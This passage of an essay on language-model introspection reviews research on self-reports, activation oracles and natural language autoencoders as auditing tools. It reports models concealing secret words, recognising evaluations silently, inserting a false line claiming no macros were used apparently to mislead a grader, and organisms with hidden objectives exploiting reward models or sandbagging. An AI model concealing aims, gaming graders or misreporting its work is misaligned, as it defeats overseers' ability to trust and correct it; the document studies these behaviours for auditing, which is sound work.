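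The delay does not always occur. When Atkinson and colleagues trained two sizes of Gemma 4, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, ever both chose well and reported accurately. In the runs where it did, its choices and reports improved together, and in the other runs the reports stayed poor. The delay in Qwen also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let the model reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate across the same series of checkpoints, although they tried this on only one training run. Perhaps the model could work out its preferences by thinking through some choices, even when it couldn't state them directly.

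A similar gap between the information in a language model's activations and what it can report appears during its original training, and narrows as training continues. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave successive versions of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1 percent). In the released base model, the probe's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.1 percent, but the model's had risen to 89.6 percent.

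The result depended heavily on where the disturbance entered the network. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. The probe's success was also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a probe located the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time even in a network with random weights. The model's ability to locate the altered sentence appeared before any preference training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that an OLMo model could detect an injection only after such training. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a generalisation about when models learn to report their states would have to specify the states and the question.

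### Where the preference is stored

Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a model could report a preference accurately only if the preference was in the right part of the network. To compare the two checkpoints, they removed the adapter from more and more layers and watched the choices and reports deteriorate. The checkpoint with accurate reports was affected five or six layers earlier in the network, so its information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

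Their explanation is that the model already had some machinery for putting information into words. That machinery can use a preference only if the network makes the preference available before the machinery runs. A preference that takes effect later in the network can still determine the choice between A and B, but it can't affect what the model says about itself.

The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had failed to give accurate reports after ordinary training. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate, and its choices still correlated with the targets at 0.75 or better. The improvement might have come from having fewer weights to train, so they also tried training only the later layers. The model's reports then had about zero accuracy when they left the first 20 or more layers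 untouched, and negative scores when they left only the first 5, 10 or 15 untouched.

I think the freezing experiment is better evidence for a lawlike link than the jump between checkpoints. Many things change between checkpoints 1,000 and 3,000, and any of them might have improved the reports. In the experiment, the researchers controlled where the preference could be stored, and the accuracy of the reports changed as their explanation predicted. The result also suggests why some models might have negative scores. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that preferences stored in later layers produce the reversed reports, and that the smaller models store them only there. But they don't explain why late storage would reverse a report instead of just making it uninformative.

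### Attribution similarity as a hedged law

If the same stored preference produces both the choices and the reports, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. To measure this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of very small adapters. The two adapters in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was built on the late checkpoint, whose reports were accurate, and the other on the early one. All 64 resulting models chose well. The researchers kept only pairs in which the correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for the late checkpoint and below 0.3 for the early one.

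They then turned each adapter up gradually from nothing to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. For choices this gives a long list of numbers, c, and for reports it gives another, r. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

The similarity score equals 1 if every part contributes to both tasks in the same proportions, and is near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In both groups, the contributions to reports peaked at layer 38. The contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate group, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

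These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This suggests a law that, other things being equal, a model reports the preference behind its choices more accurately the more its choices and reports depend on the same learned weights. So far, the evidence covers only adapters on one Qwen model that have learned a preference with five attributes, choose consistently according to it and answer in the required format without reasoning in writing first. The law predicts that groups of models with higher similarity between the two tasks, choosing and reporting, will report new characters' preferences more accurately. It also predicts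 that training which makes the tasks share more weights will improve the reports. The law would be in doubt if that training raised the similarity without making the reports more accurate, or if the difference between the groups disappeared once the models started from the same checkpoint.

Every accurate model in the main comparison came from the late starting checkpoint and every inaccurate model from the early one, so the similarity might partly reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues also examined 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone, where the accuracy of the reports varied by character. Similarity and accuracy still went together, but the correlation was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Atkinson and colleagues call this a sign of life, which seems about right to me.

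The scores also overlap too much to classify individual models reliably. Their standard deviation was 0.26 in the accurate group and 0.10 in the inaccurate one. If both groups followed bell curves, about 59 percent of the accurate models and 2 percent of the inaccurate ones would score above 0.28. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but a low score would be only weak evidence that they are inaccurate.

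Among the exceptions, a model with accurate reports but low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, which gives the right answer without using the preference. Conversely, a model could use its preference for noise to produce a report but state the reverse. It could use the same weights for both tasks and score highly on similarity, yet be wrong every time. Similarity therefore seems to measure whether reports are grounded in the preference, and it predicts accuracy only when nothing reverses or distorts the preference as the model produces the report.

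For the same reason, this would not be a bridge law of the kind Davidson rejected. Such a law would identify a given preference with a particular physical state. Attribution similarity shows only that the preference and the report have a common source, and someone could compute it without knowing what the model prefers. The experiment also avoids much of the difficulty Davidson saw in attributing attitudes, because its designers made the preferences consistent. Anyone who always picks the option with the higher score cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the regression treats any departures from consistency as noise, much as Davidson's interpreters do. A model's actual reasons for deceiving a user need not have a form that makes them this easy to attribute.

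### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

People usually know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to go by what they say and do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the corresponding hypothesis for language models, that a suitably questioned model has an advantage in interpreting itself because it can draw on internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour.

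Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of the word they would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". They trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on those same facts about the first. If the facts were all that mattered, the two models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

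On new tasks, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o, a more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for Llama. More training data didn't close the gap. Researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If it had relied on out-of-date stored knowledge, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

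But the advantage held only for a narrow range of tasks. The trained models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. In predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts, Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. To answer the question about the mountain, a model might first compute "Fuji" internally and then report its second character, a method that would work for one word but not for a whole story.

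Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

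They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured its preference from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The models did well by both methods, but the two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25 even within a single model.

Song and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own probabilities better than another model does without looking inward, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. They therefore included near-twins, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own. After controlling for similarity, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's, either for grammar or for choosing the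 next word in four sets of 1,000 texts.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves poorly before special training, and Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. The remaining dispute is over whether trained models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues compared very different models, such as Llama and GPT-4o, so the differences between them could explain some of the result. The obvious way to settle this would be to train a nearly identical model to predict the first one and see whether the first still predicts itself better. Lindsey thinks the evidence shows that models model themselves better because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of how they process anything.

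Later results are mixed too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. After they renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. They then trained other models to predict whether such an edit would change those models' behaviour.

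This training carried over to prompts from a different source and to questions with a planted hint, where models could say whether their answer would change without the hint, though they had not been trained on that task. Earlier attempts to teach models to explain themselves had mostly generalised only from one format or dataset to another. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other, each did as well as the model trained to predict itself. The models had apparently learned something useful about what affects models' answers in general, without any privileged access.

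*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the other side. It measures how much an explanation of one model's behaviour helps a second model predict what the first will do. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model having seen its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also showed the advantage.

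Any such comparison also depends on how much models differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in their test of ability was specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model's failure to show self-knowledge on that test is therefore very weak evidence that it has none. The models differed far more in two tests of whether they broke the rules they had to follow as agents. When models were given the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.11 on one test and 0.22 on the other. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better on the first test, at 0.24, and about as well on the second, at 0.21.

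A hedged law doesn't require privileged access, since a model's report could vary dependably with its state even if another model could predict that state equally well from public evidence. Privileged access also isn't enough to show that a model monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues note that a model which simulates its answer has access that an observer lacks, but doesn't have to represent anything about its own processing.

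### Reports that follow the prompt

A dependable link between state and report should also hold when the rest of the prompt changes. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper, tests this with questions about hypothetical changes to a model's activations. The researchers built steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded how each model answered a set of questions while they steered it towards each state. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model what it would say under a particular vector, such as joy. Some prompts included examples of answers the model had given under a different vector, such as anger.

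They measured which set of answers the report resembled more:

source pull = overlap with answers under the wrong vector − overlap with answers under the named vector

Overlap here means shared content words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without examples, the pull was slightly negative in all three models (−0.025 in Qwen, −0.022 in Gemma and −0.012 in Llama), so the reports leaned towards the change named in the question. With four wrong examples, the pull became positive (0.030, 0.044 and 0.114), so the reports had moved towards the examples even though the question still named the same vector.

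The examples had a small effect. When the researchers steered the models with the named vector, the pull was between −0.75 and −0.96. The examples moved Llama's reports by about 14 percent of that distance, and the other models' reports by less. The reports without examples were very close to zero, so there was little sign that even these reflected what the named vector would do.

The pull also depended on what the prompt said about the examples. When the researchers had a model first state correctly which vector the examples came from, the pull was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three models. When they had it attribute the same examples to the vector in the question, the pull was positive in Gemma (0.094) and Llama (0.041), but not in Qwen. The models therefore gave the examples more weight when the prompt presented them as relevant evidence, rather than simply copying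 nearby words.

The paper also argues briefly that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model's reports are grounded in its internal state. For any pattern of reports that a grounded model produces across different prompts, one can construct a mechanism that produces the same pattern from the prompt alone. Only changing the internal state or the surrounding evidence can distinguish the two. Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty with unrestricted maps of a network, where a perfect fit to the observed cases did not show what the network was doing.

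But the experiment is a severe test of one unusual kind of report. The joy vector was not active when the model answered, so the model had no such state to report on. It could only have simulated the vector's effect from its name, and relying on the examples was reasonable. The preference-trained models of Atkinson and colleagues would allow a fairer test, because the preference is present in the weights when the model reports it. Researchers could show such a model examples of someone else's tastes, ask about Prometheus again, and see whether it still reports that he likes noise.

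## Whether a trained translator can put activations into words

If a model's account of itself is doubtful, an auditor could read its activations instead. A probe can do this, but only for a property chosen in advance. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences, and researchers hope it will describe states that the other model would leave out or deny. But its sentences are also the output of a trained network, so they raise the same questions of accuracy and grounding as a self-report.

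### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Near the start of the network, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

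h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

This makes the added vector as long as h, whatever its original length. The operation is much like Lindsey's concept injection, except that Lindsey asked models to report what they detected without training them for the task, while an oracle is trained on about a million examples.

Some of these examples come from conversations in which hidden instructions gave an assistant a personality or a constraint, and the oracle answers questions such as what tone the assistant takes. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, for instance whether a statement is true. The rest need no labels, because the oracle receives the activations for a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after it.

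The researchers then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B would give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. It did so even though it had never trained on activations from a modified model and the word did not appear in the text. When the secret was an encoded instruction that a model followed but would not reveal, the oracle succeeded 59 percent of the time and the best earlier method 52 percent. For one of the three kinds of secret tested, getting the model to continue a sentence like "The secret is" worked better than reading its activations. Oracles also make many wrong guesses, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

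### The word an oracle could not name

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) found that, unexpectedly, an oracle read a model worse after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3 8B to each conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, using the standard questions.

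The clearest results came from models that gave clues to their secret word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret were right 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. When a model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on either word tended to miss that word.

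Probes could still recover the word from the failing oracles' own activations, and removing the effects of training from layers 18 to 23 did the most to bring the word back in their answers. A plausible explanation is that an oracle learns to disregard the word because it is present in the activations for every training example and so never helps to answer any particular question. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which all the oracles read less well, and the experiment covered only one base model and five words. But it shows that an auditor who trains a translator on a suspect model could make the translator worse at naming whatever that model most constantly conceals. Different oracles also gave different answers about the same activations, so a law linking states to descriptions would have to specify the verbaliser as well as the model.

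### Describing activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question, so an auditor can use it even when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed request for a description, along with an activation inserted where a word's vector would normally enter the network. It then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from those snippets alone. It runs them through its copy of the model's layers, up to the one the activation came from, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector.

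At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because the original model never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both parts a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off partway and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps:

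1. Take an activation from the model as it processes a text.
2. Have the verbaliser write one or more descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an activation, and measure its squared distance from the original.
4. Adjust the verbaliser to make descriptions with smaller errors more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors on the same descriptions.

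None of these steps rewards a description for being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in English, but they also build in another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code within ordinary-looking English, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of such a code.

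### Fraction of variance explained

The researchers score reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there were only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with two numbers instead of thousands. Their average is (0.6, 0), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.64. If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.4) respectively, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.20, which average 0.18. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.64, or about 0.72.

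The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, up from the 0.3 to 0.4 typical after a warm start. The formula compares vectors, not the claims in a description, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72 percent of the description is true.

The formula also gives no credit for describing what all the activations share. In the example, both begin with 0.6, and the reconstructor can supply that number from its learned vector without the text. If a model carried a hidden aim in every activation, training would not reward the verbaliser for mentioning it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only oracles, but this lack of reward is a reason to look for similar blind spots in autoencoders.

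### What the descriptions contained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the results. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. This is evidence that the description had picked out something that influences the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word.

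Another experiment avoids this problem. Hidden instructions told the model that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model along the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention any numbers. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

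The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user writing in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies in the original language.

The result most relevant to safety is about models recognising tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often descriptions of a model's activations referred to an evaluation. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any sampled token did so. The rate was 16 percent for a test of destructive actions during coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. It was 26 percent on a popular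 coding benchmark and under 1 percent in conversations with ordinary users. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the sampled descriptions did.

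The descriptions also contained false claims. One for the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. They were usually close to the truth, as when a description named the wrong source for a text about Korean royal history. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they could check those against the text itself.

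### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld object to reconstruction as the standard of success. They argue that it rewards a sentence for identifying which activation it describes, but does not test whether the sentence is right about what that activation does in the model.

Their example is a description in which one clause says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may rely only on the list of words. If so, deleting the second clause, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

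A clause that does affect the reconstruction is scored only on where it moves the vector. In the example with two numbers, if adding a false clause moved the first reconstruction from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.5), the fraction of variance explained would rise from 0.72 to 0.77.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that reconstruction depends more on true claims. But deleting false claims that were related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld note that this would be expected if the score measured closeness to the text and true claims were closer on average. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test any clause about what a state does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter standard, judging each claim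 separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. That standard still does not test whether the claim describes the computation that follows, as the clause about softening bad news is meant to do.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the descriptions are true when read in the ordinary way. If the verbaliser always wrote "rewarded" for "penalised" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back, every reconstruction would be the same as before, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave an autoencoder a warm start that made its descriptions implausible. That autoencoder explained 68 percent of the variance, against 70 percent for the standard version,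 although only 0.7 percent of its claims seemed plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard version.

Denamganaï then measured how much the descriptions help someone pick the true account of a conversation over false ones. When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors using Qwen2.5 7B's descriptions or activations closed 58 to 74 percent of the gap between uninformed and perfect choices. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, a language model reading the descriptions closed only 12 percent of the gap for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma 3 12B. The same language model closed 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions therefore helped much more with identifying the conversation than with checking its details.

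### Confirming a hypothesis when nobody can see the answer

The developers do not treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking those hypotheses with other methods, as they did when they searched the training data after seeing mentions of Russian.

The researchers followed the same procedure when Opus 4.6 ignored the output of a calculator. They had rigged the calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate trace of the computation supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but the word alone did not establish what the model intended. Because it appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, the researchers concluded that the model had registered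 the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

Šekrst and Geld reply that researchers can confirm a translator's output where confirmation is least needed. They can search training data for a language fault, but nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Rewriting prompts and steering the model show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could also represent the prompt's artificial sound or the benchmark's format.

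The steering evidence counts somewhat against the format explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the steering vector by comparing two matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. Adding the vector made descriptions refer to evaluations more often. But the vector might only have introduced the topic of testing, as injecting a vector for bread can make a model talk about bread. A better test would separate format from evidence by giving the model ordinary requests in a benchmark format, and requests in ordinary language that contain good evidence of a test. If the state were a belief, it should follow the evidence and affect the model's behaviour accordingly. This would be a real check, but it would depend on interpreting that behaviour, as Davidson would have expected.

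Attributing an intention to mislead raises the same difficulty. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever would grade the work. The false statement is suspicious on its own, but the descriptions add a claim about its purpose. Researchers could test that claim by checking whether the model still added the line when it had good reason to think nobody would grade the program.

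Researchers can answer some questions about causes by rerunning the model. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran them without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors learned little about its influence from them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3 8B, in which scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training and giving the verbaliser more layers and earlier tokens did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that explanation, at least for the models Denamganaï tested.

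Verbalisers did no better with behaviour in ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues, in their study of prompt edits, asked an agent to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with an oracle or an autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed behaviour, so readers would have to infer most of the causal links themselves.

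Bazzani and Mossing had a more encouraging result with invented facts. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up an answer without saying so. The descriptions of its activations included phrases like "mock license records", and the researchers' scoring method wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of transcripts without a fabrication. But the results varied too much between training runs to compare autoencoders. A description that calls a record fake suggests that the model represents it as fake, but does not show that the model meant to mislead anyone.

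### Whose knowledge the words express

A description can be true without revealing anything about the model's own states. The verbaliser might recover the text the model was processing and base its description on that, or it might use facts stored in its own weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, the descriptions seemed to contain nothing the verbaliser couldn't have learned from the model's input. An auditor who already has the transcript gains little from such a description.

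Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles in a way that excludes both possibilities. They taught models facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked an oracle a question about that person, such as their favourite food. The answer was not in the text. It was not in the oracle's weights, because the oracle had trained on the original model, which had not learned these facts. The oracle was right about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5 percent for an open model without oracle training.

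So oracles can extract some information that exists only in another model's weights. But when asked directly about these people, the models answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. A translator is more useful when a model will not give the answer, as with the secret words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original models' activations from those of secret-keeping versions and had an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

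Other results are harder to attribute. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to audit a model with a planted hidden objective, the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so it began with some knowledge of the planted facts. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3 8B could usually identify a writer's native language, age group or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the writing itself. They take this as a sign that the model has knowledge it cannot report. However, the verbaliser may have drawn some of these conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate from the writing alone, so the writing contained clues that a stronger model could use.

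### Three conditions on a description

Šekrst and Geld would still use autoencoders in safety work under three conditions. One of these, independence, requires a check that could refute the description and that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. They suggest editing a clause about what a state does and passing both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the clause, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can steer the model along the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. The experiment with rewarded numbers came close to this test, but Šekrst and Geld note that the state might have been a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain numbers, rather than a belief about rewards.

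Šekrst and Geld's reference condition requires a description to be about a state as well as caused by it. The round trip meets the Causation condition from Šekrst's earlier work, because the sentence depends on the activation. But the sentence also depends on the verbaliser's prompt, the summaries used in the warm start and the style penalty. Šekrst and Geld therefore want to put the clauses that identify a state and the clauses that explain it in separate fields, so that readers can see which clauses the reconstruction score supports.

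The stakes condition requires stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. For exploratory work, a published error rate and separate fields may be enough. A claim about a model's purposes would have to pass an intervention test before it went into an audit record. The rate of false claims about the text would also serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing.

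That estimate is a sensible precaution, but it is not guaranteed to be a minimum and could become less informative as autoencoders improve. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a grading model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They instructed the grading model to ignore anything it could not check, including claims about the inner state of the model being described. Such training can make a verbaliser more accurate about the text without making it more accurate about the model's reasons, so a lower rate of visible errors would not by itself justify more trust in its descriptions of those reasons.

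## How much weight an audit can give to a self-report

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a hidden objective, an aim it pursues without disclosing it, or whether the model acted for the reason it gives after an incident. A self-report can help answer either question even if no strict law connects such reports with the truth. Doctors rely on imperfect tests because they know roughly how often the tests are wrong in people who have the disease and in people who don't. An auditor needs the corresponding two error rates for a model's answers.

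### What a denial is worth

Let H be the hypothesis that a model has a hidden objective. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(report if H is true) / P(report if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A report supports H if the ratio is above 1 and counts against H if it is below 1. If the ratio is 1, the report provides no evidence about H, even if the report is true.

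Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of models have a hidden objective, and that when asked, 90 percent of those models and 98 percent of the others deny having one. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a hidden objective and 45 of them deny it. Of the 950 without one, 931 deny it. So 45 of the 976 denials are false, and a denial lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 5 to 4.6 percent. The remaining 24 models confess, 19 of them falsely, so a confession raises the probability from 5 to 21 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, for a denial and 0.10/0.02, or 5, for a confession.

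A model that has learned to deny its objective will probably deny it however the question is worded, so later denials add little to the first. An auditor who treated denials to ten wordings as independent would apply the ratio ten times and arrive at 2.2 percent, giving the denials too much weight.

Auditors usually have to estimate the error rates from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait in order to test ways of detecting it. The table shows what happens if the organisms differ from the audited model. The starting probability is still 5 percent, and the rates are again invented.

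| Case | Denial rate with a hidden objective | Denial rate without one | Probability after a denial | Probability after a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 98% | 4.6% | 21% |
| Organisms that confess readily | 50% | 98% | 2.6% | 57% |
| A model that conceals well | 99% | 98% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| A model prone to false confessions | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

An auditor might measure the rates on organisms that confess readily and then question a model that conceals well. The auditor would think that a denial had roughly halved the probability of a hidden objective, when it had not changed it. A confession would be even more misleading, because it would look like strong evidence of a hidden objective when it was weak evidence against one.

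### Models that confess to things they do not do

False confessions are common in at least one widely used model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B and a model organism built from it 22 yes-or-no questions. The organism's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The unmodified Llama had no such objective, but it said it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose to users.

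The published answers include replies to 11 questions for which a truthful "yes" would have exposed the organism. The organism said yes to three of them and the unmodified model said yes to four, so a yes did not help to tell them apart. Both models also said that they had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. Two models and a few overlapping questions are not enough to estimate general rates, but they show that a simple questionnaire can fail badly.

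The rate of false confessions also varied between models. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed three times and Llama 3.1 8B six times, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI never did. On 160 questions about four other traits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 19 percent of the time and two Qwen models at most 2.5 percent. An auditor would therefore do best to measure this rate on the model being audited, using a version from before the suspect training if the developer has kept one.

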